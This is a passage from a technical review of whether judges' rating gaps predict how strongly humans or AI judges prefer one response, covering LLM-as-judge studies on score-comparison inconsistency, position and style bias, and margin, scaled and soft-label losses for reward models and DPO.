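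A second dataset, PluriHarms, suggests that this mixing affects the figures. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI assistant were, from 0 to 100. The ranking that Shi and colleagues built from AI comparisons matched the human order on 75.7 percent of pairs in which one person rated two requests and 73.0 percent of pairs in which two people rated the same request. It matched on 78.9 percent of pairs in which both the person and the request differed, and these made up 98 percent of all pairs. A figure pooled in this way is little guide to comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, which is the case that matters for training.

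The AI judges were also predicting someone else's rating rather than choosing the response they thought better. The iNews figures do show that an order built from comparisons is less likely to match human ratings when those ratings are close.

### Agreement in four steps

A curve needs more than two points. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, divided 76 pairs into four equal groups by the size of the gap and reported agreement for each. The items were proofs in topology, a branch of mathematics, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. No judge rated them. A program calculated how unusual each proof was from the earlier results it relied on:

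$$S = \sum_i w_i \left[-\log q(f_i)\right]$$

Each *f* is a family of earlier results that the proof uses, and *w* is its weight. *q* is the probability that a proof of a similar statement would use that family, estimated from the proofs already in the library. A proof gets a high score if it relies on tools rarely used to prove similar theorems.

Three mathematicians then read the proofs in pairs, without seeing the scores, and chose the one that took the less standard route. The table shows how often the majority chose the proof with the higher score.

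| Size of the score gap | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 12 of 19 (63%) | 41–81% |
| Second quarter | 11 of 19 (58%) | 36–77% |
| Third quarter | 14 of 19 (74%) | 51–88% |
| Largest quarter | 16 of 19 (84%) | 62–95% |

Agreement is highest at the widest gaps, but it dips in the second quarter, and all four intervals overlap. Somani claims only that agreement tends to be higher at the largest gaps than at the smallest, but even that is stronger than the data support. If the gap made no difference, two groups of 19 pairs would still differ by as much as the smallest and largest quarters do about one time in four. Merging the quarters into two halves gives 61 percent agreement for smaller gaps and 79 percent for larger ones, a difference that could also be chance. To reliably detect a true rise from 63 to 84 percent, a study would need around 65 pairs in each of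 the two groups, more than three times as many as there were.

Twelve of the 76 pairs were clear contrasts that Somani picked by hand, and the mathematicians sided with the higher score in 11 of them. If most of those 12 had wide gaps, part of the rise in agreement at the widest gaps reflects the selection. Agreement was 66 percent on the other 64 pairs, which Somani chose to cover a range of gaps.

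The human verdicts were also noisy. The three mathematicians all agreed on only 49 of the 76 pairs and split two to one on the other 27, so even a perfect measure of unusualness would miss some of the majority's choices. Somani excluded a fourth mathematician's answers after finding a median time of seven seconds on pairs that should have taken at least a minute and a half.

GPT-5-mini, which read both proofs and compared them directly, matched the majority on 60 of the 76 pairs. The calculated scores matched the majority on 53, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When Somani ran the same test again, GPT-5-mini changed its answer on 17 of 100 presentations.

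*PriorProof* is weak evidence about absolute ratings because its scores come from a formula, which gives the same proof the same score every time. The score gaps therefore contain none of the random error that a human or AI rater would add. The curve can only measure any mismatch between the scores and what mathematicians mean by an unusual route. The curve from *ReFigBench*, where an automated judge gave the scores, is closer to how developers use AI scores.

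### Averaged ratings and very wide gaps

When the rating gap is large, judges can be almost unanimous. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed eight people ten pairs of captioned images and asked which caption fitted its image better. The items came from an existing dataset in which other people, a little over four per caption on average, had rated each caption from 1 to 5. The majority chose the item with the higher average rating in all ten pairs, and 78 of the 80 individual votes went to the higher-rated item.

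Most of these pairs were easy, with average ratings two to four points apart on a scale that spans four points. The two dissenting votes were on pairs with gaps of 2.0 and 2.25. The experiment confirms that people side with the higher-rated item when one caption is good and the other is plainly wrong, but it doesn't show what happens at gaps of half a point or a point, which are the ones a developer would be unsure about.

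Averaging the ratings probably helped too. The same eight people also rated ten captions, and their individual scores varied a lot. For one caption with an average of 2.75 in the original dataset, three people gave a 1, three gave a 2 and two gave a 5. A gap between two ratings from one of these people would be a much poorer guide to which caption judges prefer than a gap between two averages.

Extending the earlier worked example of rating error to wider gaps shows how much averaging can change the expected share of judges preferring the higher-rated response:

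| Observed gap | One rater per response | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 57% | 63% |
| 2 points | 64% | 75% |
| 3 points | 71% | 84% |
| 4 points | 76% | 90% |

The judges and the quality of the responses are the same in both columns, and only the ratings differ. With single ratings, about a quarter of judges still prefer the lower-rated response at a four-point gap. Averaged ratings reach roughly the same level of agreement at a two-point gap, so a minimum gap that works well in one dataset may not work well in another. Agreement was higher still in the experiment, partly because its captions differed far more than the responses in this example.

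### The same experts rating and comparing

All the studies so far used different judges for rating and comparing, or an AI judge for one of the two. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people do both. Fifteen specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 works, with five specialists each for landscapes, figures, and flowers and birds. They first rated each painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of paintings from that category, choosing one or calling a tie on each of the five qualities.

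Each category had 612 pairs, and all five of its experts judged every pair. The researchers also converted each expert's ratings into verdicts on those pairs, counting equal ratings as ties. The table shows how much the experts agreed with one another under each method.

| Agreement among the five experts | Direct comparisons | Converted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| At least four agree | 65.6% | 52.7% |
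| All five agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) | 0.37 | 0.31 |

Experts agreed more when they compared the paintings directly. The same experts judged the same paintings with both methods, so differences in people or paintings can't explain this. Practice could explain part of it, because the comparisons always came second, when the experts already knew the paintings.

The coarse scale may also have contributed, since some experts may score a slightly better painting one point higher while others give both the same score. The chance-corrected figures, which adjust for how often each verdict occurs, are closer together than the raw percentages.

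The experts used the scale very differently, even though they had studied reference paintings for each score level beforehand and could look at them again while rating. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave the extreme scores, 1 or 5, only 10 percent of the time, while another gave them 81 percent of the time. A developer who pools gaps from several raters and applies one threshold would keep many pairs from raters who favour extreme scores and few from those who avoid them.

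The one clear advantage of ratings was that they took less time. The experts spent about 7 hours rating the paintings and 108 hours comparing them, mostly because comparing required more judgments. Fifty paintings produce over a thousand possible pairs, and Zhao and colleagues used half of them. The time saved explains why a developer would want rating gaps to predict how strongly judges prefer one item.

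The agreement figures describe each method separately, so they don't show how often an expert's comparison matched the same expert's ratings, or whether the two matched more often at larger gaps. But each of the study's 45,900 comparisons comes with two ratings from the same expert on the same quality. These data are enough to plot agreement for every gap size and to separate gaps by their position on the scale, which a test of the strong claim requires. Neither the iNews contrast nor the *PriorProof* groups separate gaps this way.

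Such a curve would not reach 100 percent on average, because the experts did not always repeat their own verdicts. When each expert judged 30 pairs a second time, they gave the same verdict for 78 to 93 percent of them. Leaving ties aside, even the best possible prediction would match the least consistent expert's choices only about 88 percent of the time, and the most consistent expert's about 97 percent.

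## AI judges whose scores and choices disagree

The same AI judge can score two responses separately and then compare them directly, so researchers can test whether its rating gaps predict its own choices. The result can't be affected by differences in taste between two groups of people, which complicated the crowdworker experiment. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) call a mismatch between the two methods *score-comparison inconsistency*. They count mismatches as Bansal and colleagues did, including pairs where only one method gives a tie, although the abstract mentions only pairs in which the lower-rated response wins.

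The researchers took 580 questions from two public test sets and collected answers from models ranging from Alpaca-13B to GPT-4o. Judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 and compared about 10,800 pairs in both orders. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Scores and comparisons conflicted on 23 percent of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28 percent for GPT-4o and 37 percent for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. All three rates are well below the 58 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo in Bansal and colleagues' data, where all the responses came from one small model.

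The scores and choices of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, conflicted on 59 percent of pairs, about twice the rate of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. In a smaller test, three judges rated factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, and their conflict rates averaged 46 to 52 percent.

The paper does not break these rates down by the size of the rating gap, so it can't show whether a three-point gap predicts a judge's choice better than a one-point gap.

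### Close and distant answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering this with Sage, a test that varies how similar the answers are. Sage has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models, ranging from the strong Gemini-2.5-Pro to the tiny Llama-3.2-1B. In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote all six.

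"Close" here means that the answers share a source, not that the judge gave them similar scores. The researchers checked whether the hard answers were closer in quality by scoring them with a separate reward model and dividing the standard deviation of each set of six scores by its mean. This ratio was lower for the hard answers. The evidence is imperfect because a higher mean also lowers the ratio, and the hard version contains no weak models, which may raise its mean. But people also took longer to compare the hard answers, 10.4 minutes per pair against 7.3.

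The table shows how often each judge's scores and choices matched, and how often its choice changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Each judge scored every answer twice, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

| Judge | Scores match choices: easy | Scores match choices: hard | Verdict changes with order: easy | Verdict changes with order: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% | 14.3% | 43.6% |
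| GPT-4o-mini | 70.2% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5% | 40.3% | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 53.1% | 20.2% | 15.7% | 46.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that inconsistency in the judges' comparisons rose by about 200 percent on the hard answers. That figure doesn't measure whether the comparisons matched the judges' scores. Across all thirteen judges, the average share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers nearly tripled, from about 15 to 41 percent.

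Scores and choices also matched less often for every judge. On the hard answers, they matched less than 50 percent of the time, which is below the rate expected if both winners were picked at random. Tied scores presumably counted as mismatches whenever the comparison produced a winner, and answers from a single model are likely to tie often, so the low rate doesn't mean that the scores usually favored the wrong answer.

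Unstable comparisons can't be the main reason for the mismatches either, and coarse scores are a more likely cause. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the most stable comparisons of all thirteen judges, yet on the hard answers its scores matched its choices less often than Llama-3.1-8B's did.

Feng and colleagues also blame shifting criteria, which they call *situational preference*. They had judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. The share of verdicts that changed with the order of the answers fell by 16 percent of its original value. Most of the instability remained, so shifting criteria seem to explain only part of it.

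Other evidence also links conflicting judgments to pairs of similar quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5's direct comparisons were 66.3 percent accurate on pairs with small differences in reference quality and 94.1 percent accurate on pairs with large ones. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people both depend on how close the pair is. It adds that the comparisons causing most of the inconsistency often matter least for ranking.

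That is reassuring for someone ranking models of very different ability, but less so for a developer making preference data, who often draws every response from the model in training and so works mostly with close pairs. These studies also all measure closeness by something other than the judge's own scores, so they don't show how large a rating gap has to be before the judge's choice becomes predictable.

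### Recovering differences that whole-number scores hide

If coarse scores cause many of the conflicts, finer scores should remove some of them. A language model assigns a probability to every word or number it might write next. A judge's score is normally the most likely number or a random draw from these probabilities, so it leaves out most of the information in them.

In an example from *TrustJudge*, a judge rating a travel blog post gave a 62 percent probability to a score of 3 and 38 percent to a score of 4. Suppose that a second post had a 95 percent probability of a 3 and 5 percent of a 4. The most likely score is 3 for both, so the rating gap is zero. The *expected score*, which weights every possible score by its probability, separates them:

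$$0.62 \times 3 + 0.38 \times 4 = 3.38 \qquad\qquad 0.95 \times 3 + 0.05 \times 4 = 3.05$$

The gap is now 0.33 points in favour of the first post.

Wang, Song and colleagues combine this with a finer scale. They ask the judge for a score out of 100 and read the probability of each possible score. They then adjust the probabilities to add up to 1, since the model also gives some probability to words that aren't scores. Finally, they calculate the expected score and convert it back to the five-point scale. This reduced conflicts with the direct comparisons for all four main judges:

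| Judge | Conflicts with whole-number scores | Conflicts with expected scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |

Using expected scores on the original five-point scale cut the rate to 17.1 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. That step alone helped GPT-4o less, cutting its rate to 25.5 percent.

Many conflicts remain, but some may come from how conflict is defined. Expected scores are rarely identical, so a pair that the judge calls equal in a direct comparison will usually count as a conflict. The researchers recommend treating very small gaps as ties, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

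The size of the repaired gaps is also unclear. The text describes ordinary probabilities that add up to 1, but the printed formula applies an exponential function to those probabilities. Taken literally, the formula would shrink the 0.33-point gap in the example to about 0.06. The better post would still score higher, but a developer who trained on the size of the gap would get a very different number.

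Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether a judge's expected score, averaged over its probabilities, picks the right response more often than its most likely answer. They used four judges and two sets of human preferences, and had the judges both score responses separately and compare them directly. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

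When judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9, using the expected score (the average weighted by the judge's probabilities) instead of the most likely score improved accuracy almost entirely by breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 percent of pairs in RewardBench, a set of responses with known preferences. The expected score picked the preferred response in 72 percent of those pairs, and the two methods were about equally accurate on the rest. Because a tie counted as half right, overall accuracy rose from 84.0 to 88.0 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, which tied on 35 percent of pairs, it rose from 72.2 to 79.3 percent. A rating gap of zero can therefore hide a difference in the probabilities the judge assigns to each score.

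A finer scale doesn't always reduce ties if the developer still uses the judge's most likely score. When Wang, Zhang and Choi replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20 percent of pairs, slightly more than before. Judges strongly favour multiples of five on such a scale, so they leave most of it unused.

The researchers also tested how well score gaps predict the share of people who prefer each response, which is closer to preference strength. They divided each gap between expected scores by a measure of the typical difference between the two scores, then compared the result with that share. For GPT-4o, the average squared error was 0.097 with expected scores and 0.145 with its most likely scores. This suggests that finer gaps help somewhat in predicting how many people will agree. But the most likely scores could predict only a unanimous choice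 or an even split, so some of the improvement may come from making less extreme predictions.

### What written reasoning does to the gap

Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before scoring. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this narrows the judge's probability distribution over scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

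Suppose a judge can't tell whether a step in a solution is valid, and would give the solution a 7 if it is and a 3 if it isn't. If the judge scores without first writing an explanation, it can spread its probability over both scores. Once it has written that the step is wrong, nearly all the probability moves to 3, and the scores no longer reflect its earlier doubt. Two solutions that raised different amounts of doubt can then both receive a 3, with almost the same expected score.

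In the experiments, explanations reduced the rate of ties between most likely scores from 17 to 13 percent for GPT-4o and from 35 to 27 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. But they also made expected scores worse at breaking the remaining ties, with accuracy on those pairs falling from 72 to 64 percent for GPT-4o and from 69 to 60 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Overall accuracy with expected scores barely changed for GPT-4o but dropped from 79.3 to 72.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

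Explanations can still help when a judge compares two responses directly. They made Llama-3.1-8B's choices more accurate, and Feng and colleagues found that removing them generally made judges' choices less stable on easy answers. A developer might therefore want explanations for comparisons but not for scores. Averaging the scores from several separate explanations might also preserve the judge's uncertainty, but Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this.

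Finer scores seem to help training only modestly so far. Wang, Song and colleagues used DPO on response pairs chosen with either five-point scores or expected scores out of 100. Switching to the expected scores raised the length-adjusted win rate on 805 test questions from 19.1 to 20.5 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.8 to 18.5 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. In the text, they report much larger unadjusted gains of 16.2 and 10.7 points over the five-point scores, but their table shows that these are gains over the models before DPO.

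### Repeating the same comparison

Rating gaps should also predict how stable a judge's choices are. Yagubyan (2026) tested this in *The Coin Flip Judge?* with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges. For each of 29 tasks, the judges compared a response from GPT-4o-mini with one from GPT-4o 50 times, in random order. They also scored each response 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10.

The average gap between the mean scores was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both sets of responses averaged above 9, which left little room for larger gaps. In the comparisons, 13.6 percent of repetitions went against the judge's most common verdict for that task. Judges kept picking winners when their scores hardly differed, which Yagubyan calls the "pairwise-pointwise paradox", and many of the tasks with tiny gaps had unstable verdicts.

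If score gaps predict how strongly a judge prefers one response, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the judge's choices will flip often when the gap is tiny. The instability is therefore consistent with score gaps being predictive. Stable choices between responses with equal scores would be evidence against that.

The choices seem too stable for such small gaps. Yagubyan estimates that repeated scores of the same response have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If a judge compared responses by scoring each one and subtracting, and the errors followed a bell curve, it would pick the lower-rated response about 41 percent of the time at a gap of 0.19 and 34 percent at a gap of 0.36. The observed flip rates were 13.3 and 13.9 percent. Either the comparisons picked up differences that the scores missed, or something unrelated to quality consistently biased the choices in one direction.

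GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 8 of the 29 tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 10. The paper has no table of flips by gap size, so these may be the tasks with the widest score gaps. But even if every other task had a gap of zero, the reported averages imply an average gap on the stable tasks of only about 0.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.0 for GPT-4.1-mini. A judge can apparently make a very stable choice when the gap is small, but the paper doesn't establish that it can when the gap is zero.

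Stability also depends on the judge's temperature setting. These results used a temperature of 1, which draws each answer at random according to its probability. At a temperature of 0, where the model should always give its most likely answer, the flip rate fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. A judge that gives an answer a 51 percent probability would then choose it as consistently as one that gives it 99 percent. Repeating a comparison can therefore measure preference strength only if the setup lets the judge's answers vary according to their probabilities.

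### Position bias

Some choices reflect *position bias*, the tendency to favour the first response shown, or the second. A developer who shows each pair in only one order can mistake this bias for a preference based on the responses' content.

Feng and colleagues swapped the order of the responses in 1,120 pairs. The judge's verdict differed after the swap on 25 percent of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44 percent for Qwen3-4B and 76 percent for Llama3-8B. Random variation can also change a verdict, so these figures don't measure position bias alone.

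Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 72 percent of tasks, but the evidence is unclear because the paper uses "A" both for the response shown first and for the one GPT-4o-mini wrote. These can't always be the same when the order is random. If "A" means the response GPT-4o-mini wrote, the 72 percent may show a judge favouring its own responses. If "A" means the response shown first, the judge always chose the same position on the tasks with no flips, so its stability on those tasks isn't evidence of quality.

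The order in which responses are shown affects AI judges' choices most when the responses are close in quality. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had AI judges compare passages that differed in how well they answered a search query, and counted a pair as a tie if the choice changed with the order. Ties became more common as the passages' relevance grades got closer, while the judges seldom preferred the worse passage in both orders. The judges' stated confidence didn't help identify errors. Gemma's averaged 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

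A judge's choice can be informative even if it changes with the order of the responses. Suppose a judge gives response A a 90 percent chance of being better when A comes first, but only 45 percent when A comes second. Counting only the winner in each order gives a tie. Averaging the probabilities before picking a winner gives A 67.5 percent, because the judge prefers A more strongly in the first order than it prefers B in the second. In one test by Wang, Zhang and Choi, averaging first raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7 to 73.1 percent.

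Combining a judge's probabilities from both response orders also made its choices easier to represent with scores. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can predict all three choices. Wang, Song and colleagues looked for such cycles, and for contradictions involving ties, in groups of five responses. With Llama-3.1-70B, they found at least one cycle or contradiction in 15.2 percent of groups when they counted a choice that changed with the order as a tie, and in 4.4 percent when they combined the probabilities.

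### Strong choices over superficial differences

Judges can also make stable comparisons for the wrong reason. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a response's style affects comparisons more than it affects separate scores. In one experiment, they took responses that followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions, which a program could check, and made more assertive, wordy or flattering versions. They told the judges, four Llama and Qwen models, to consider only the formatting, so every pair should have been a tie.

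Judges gave both responses the same score in 85 to 93 percent of these pairs when rating them separately, but called a tie in only 2 to 7 percent when comparing them directly. Position bias is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers combined results from both orders. The judges tended to prefer the restyled versions, even when the rating gap was zero. If rating gaps perfectly predicted preferences, judges would show no consistent preference between responses with equal scores.

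Style may affect the scores more than it appears to. Tripathi and colleagues say they used probability-weighted scores. These would almost never be identical, so the ties probably come from rounding. The unrounded scores might have shown a slight preference for the same style.

In a second experiment, the researchers took pairs of ordinary chatbot answers and told a model to rewrite only the one the judge had rejected, changing its tone but keeping its facts, including any errors. The judge switched its preference to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of direct comparisons, but in only 9 percent of cases when it scored the answers separately. Coarse scores may explain part of this difference, since they can miss real improvements as easily as superficial ones. Tone can also be a legitimate reason to prefer a chatbot's answer, so not every switch is a mistake.

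In a third experiment, researchers made one response objectively worse by having it break one, two or all three of the formatting instructions, then made its tone more assertive. The assertive tone sharply reduced the accuracy of direct comparisons, mainly when the response broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed the accuracy of separate scores. Superficial features therefore seem to affect comparisons most when the real difference in quality is small.

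By contrast, in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5's choices between responses with tied scores usually matched the reference standard. Those responses differed in quality by that standard, whereas Tripathi and colleagues deliberately made theirs equal. GPT-5 is also a much stronger judge than the models they tested. A clear choice between responses with tied scores can therefore reflect either a real difference in quality that the scores missed or a preference for style. To tell which, a developer needs an independent measure of quality, such as a program that checks the answers.

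## Three ways to use a gap in training

Rating gaps predict direct comparisons only imperfectly, so training on a gap's size is riskier than training on its direction. The added risk depends on how the size is used in the *loss*, the number that training tries to minimize. Developers have used the size to set the lead that the preferred response must reach, the weight of the pair, or a target probability.

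### Four losses in one notation

All four losses depend on the model's *lead*, written *d*: its score for the recorded winner minus its score for the loser. A reward model outputs these scores directly. In DPO, they come from the language model's own probabilities:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here π(*y*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y*, π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) is the probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. A response's score rises as training makes it more likely than it was at the start. With σ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model, the same formulas then cover reward models and DPO:

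$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary:} \quad & -\log \sigma(d) \\
\text{Margin:} \quad & -\log \sigma(d - m) \\
\text{Scaled:} \quad & -k \log \sigma(d) \\
\text{Soft label:} \quad & -t \log \sigma(d) - (1 - t) \log \sigma(-d)
\end{aligned}
$$

The ordinary loss trains the model to score the winner higher than the loser. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, but more and more slowly, so pairs where the winner already has a large lead have little effect on training.

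The margin loss subtracts *m* from the winner's lead, so a lead of *m* gives the same loss that a lead of zero gives without the margin. In an example from Lambert, ratings of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) brought this loss to DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, and they also describe it in terms of probability. If both scores contain random noise, the ordinary loss depends on the chance that the winner still scores higher, and the margin loss depends on the chance that it scores higher by more than *m*.

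Rating points and model scores have different units, so Amini and colleagues multiply the gap, or some increasing function of it, by a constant that the developer has to tune. If β is 0.1, for example, the model reaches a margin of 1 only when training has raised the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by a factor of about 22,000. In a long response, small changes to each word's probability can produce a factor that large because they multiply.

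Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced the scaled loss in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. It multiplies the ordinary loss for each pair by a weight *k*, which they compare to showing the model pairs with a strong preference more often. A pair with a weight of 3 counts three times, but the model doesn't have to score the preferred response higher by any particular margin.

A soft label replaces the definite winner with a target probability *t*. The loss is lowest when σ(*d*) equals *t*, so it rises when the model is either too confident or not confident enough. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) explains that the target can be the share of judges who chose the winner, or a developer can calculate it from a score gap using the Bradley–Terry formula.

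Papers do not use the names of these losses consistently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines a "Bradley-Terry Loss with Margin" that multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 3 or 10, which makes it a scaled loss.

### One pair under each loss

Suppose a pair has a strength of 3 and the model currently gives the winner a lead of 1. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues calculate an ordinary loss of 0.313, a margin loss of 2.127 and a scaled loss of 0.940. They see the high margin loss as a problem because the model already scores the winner higher, and training might undo that.

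But training depends on the slope of a loss, not its value. The slope here is how fast the loss falls as the lead *d* grows, which is 1 − σ(*d*) for the ordinary loss, 1 − σ(*d* − *m*) for the margin loss and *k*(1 − σ(*d*)) for the scaled loss. The table gives each loss for a pair of strength 3, with the slope in brackets.

| Model's lead | Ordinary | Margin (*m* = 3) | Scaled (*k* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
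| −3 (badly wrong) | 3.049 (0.95) | 6.002 (1.00) | 9.146 (2.86) |
| 1 (right, but by too little) | 0.313 (0.27) | 2.127 (0.88) | 0.940 (0.81) |
| 3 (right by the full margin) | 0.049 (0.05) | 0.693 (0.50) | 0.146 (0.14) |

At a lead of 1, the margin loss is more than twice the scaled loss, yet the two push the lead up almost equally hard. The margin loss can't directly undo a correct prediction on this pair, though it may do so on other pairs by drawing training effort away from them. Their pushes differ more at the extremes. When the model is badly wrong, the scaled loss pushes almost three times as hard, because the push from the margin loss never exceeds 1. When the model already leads by 3, the margin loss still pushes at half its full strength, while the scaled loss has nearly stopped pushing.

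With a soft label *t* of 95 percent, the push is *t* − σ(*d*), which is 0.22 at a lead *d* of 1, slightly less than under the ordinary loss. Once the lead passes 2.94, the push reverses and reduces the lead. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, argue that varying the margin from pair to pair is a kind of label softening. However, their derivation equates the values of the two losses, not their slopes, which determine the push. Raising a margin strengthens the push towards the recorded winner, while softening a label weakens it.

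### What each loss teaches when the records conflict

Under the ordinary, margin and scaled losses, a lead can always grow a little more, so a pair with only one verdict never settles. Conflicting verdicts are what stop the growth. Suppose that, among pairs that look alike to the model, response A is the recorded winner with probability *p* and response B with probability 1 − *p*. If *u* is A's lead over B, the average ordinary loss is

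$$-p \log \sigma(u) - (1 - p) \log \sigma(-u)$$

Its derivative is σ(*u*) − *p*, which is zero when

$$u = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

If judges choose A 75 percent of the time, the model learns a lead of 1.10 for A, which is the lead at which the Bradley–Terry formula gives 75 percent. So with enough similar pairs, a model trained with the ordinary loss learns preference strength, meaning the share of judges who choose a response, without using any gaps.

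A fixed weight *k* multiplies both terms of the average loss, so the derivative becomes *k*(σ(*u*) − *p*) and the same *u* still minimises the loss. The weight does change how much each pair counts relative to the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the ordinary loss minimises the average mismatch between true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair counted according to how often it appears in the data. Weighting a pair has the same effect as changing how often it appears. A model flexible enough to match every probability would learn the same leads with or without weights, but a more limited one fits the heavily weighted pairs better at the expense of the rest.

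A margin does change the answer. The model now loses *m* from its lead whichever response the record favours, and the average loss is lowest when

$$p\,\sigma(m - u) = (1 - p)\,\sigma(m + u)$$

Solving for *u* gives

$$u = \log \frac{(2p - 1) + \sqrt{(2p - 1)^2 + 4p(1 - p)e^{-2m}}}{2(1 - p)e^{-m}}$$

The table shows the learned lead for three levels of agreement.

| Share of records favouring A | Ordinary or scaled | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
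|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 |

At 75 percent agreement, a margin of 1 raises the learned lead from 1.10 to 1.78, which corresponds to 86 percent agreement under the Bradley–Terry formula. The margin leaves the lead at zero for an even split and adds more as agreement rises. A misleading gap can still do a lot of harm. A pair with 55 percent agreement and a margin of 3 gets a larger learned lead (1.55) than a pair with 75 percent agreement and no margin (1.10).

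With a soft label, the learned lead depends on what the target describes. Suppose the developer sets one target for the pair, so that A should win with probability *t* whatever any single judge recorded. The learned lead is then log(*t*/(1 − *t*)), which doesn't depend on *p*. If the developer computes *t* from a rating gap with the Bradley–Terry formula, this lead is the gap times the constant that converts rating points into units of quality, so the model reproduces the curve the developer assumed.

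If the developer instead softens each verdict by giving the winning response a target of *t*, the average target for A is *pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*). When *p* and *t* are both 75 percent, that average is 62.5 percent, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.51, because the disagreement counts twice.

### Which losses need the size to be right

The margin and soft-label losses train the model on the size of the gap, so they rely on something close to the strong claim, that equal gaps mean equally strong preferences. In the earlier worked example with one rater per response, 71 percent of judges preferred the higher-rated response at a three-point gap. A developer who ignored rating error and treated one rating point as one unit of quality would set the soft label at 95 percent, teaching the model that the higher-rated response leads by 3 units instead of 0.9. More data of the same kind wouldn't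 correct this, because every label would be calculated from the same mistaken assumption.

Differences between raters cause a similar problem. If some raters favour extreme scores, as some of the painting experts did, the margin loss would require larger leads on the pairs they rated. The scaled loss would give those pairs more weight but wouldn't require a larger lead.

Tied ratings are a problem for soft labels in particular. A gap of zero becomes a target of 50 percent, so training pulls the two scores together. That is reasonable if judges are evenly split, but equal ratings can also hide a real difference, which a soft label would train away. A weight of zero would skip the pair instead. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also argues against pulling the scores of near-equal pairs together. It instead multiplies the model's lead by 2*t* − 1 inside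 the ordinary DPO loss, so pairs with targets near 50 percent have almost no effect.

A more basic objection, from Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, is that none of the three modified losses comes from a model of how people assign degrees of preference. Developers choose the numbers by hand, with nothing in the data to show that they are right. For stated strengths from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", the paper's examples are margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, or soft labels of 95, 85, 75 and 65 percent.

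Their own method learns the boundaries between the categories along with the scores. If the boundaries settled at 0.5 and 1.8, a lead of 1 would best fit "slightly better" and a lead of 2.5 would best fit "better". A lead can then be too large for its label as well as too small. The categories no longer have to be evenly spaced, but they must be in the right order, and "much better" must still mean roughly the same thing on every prompt.

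### Weights when some labels are wrong

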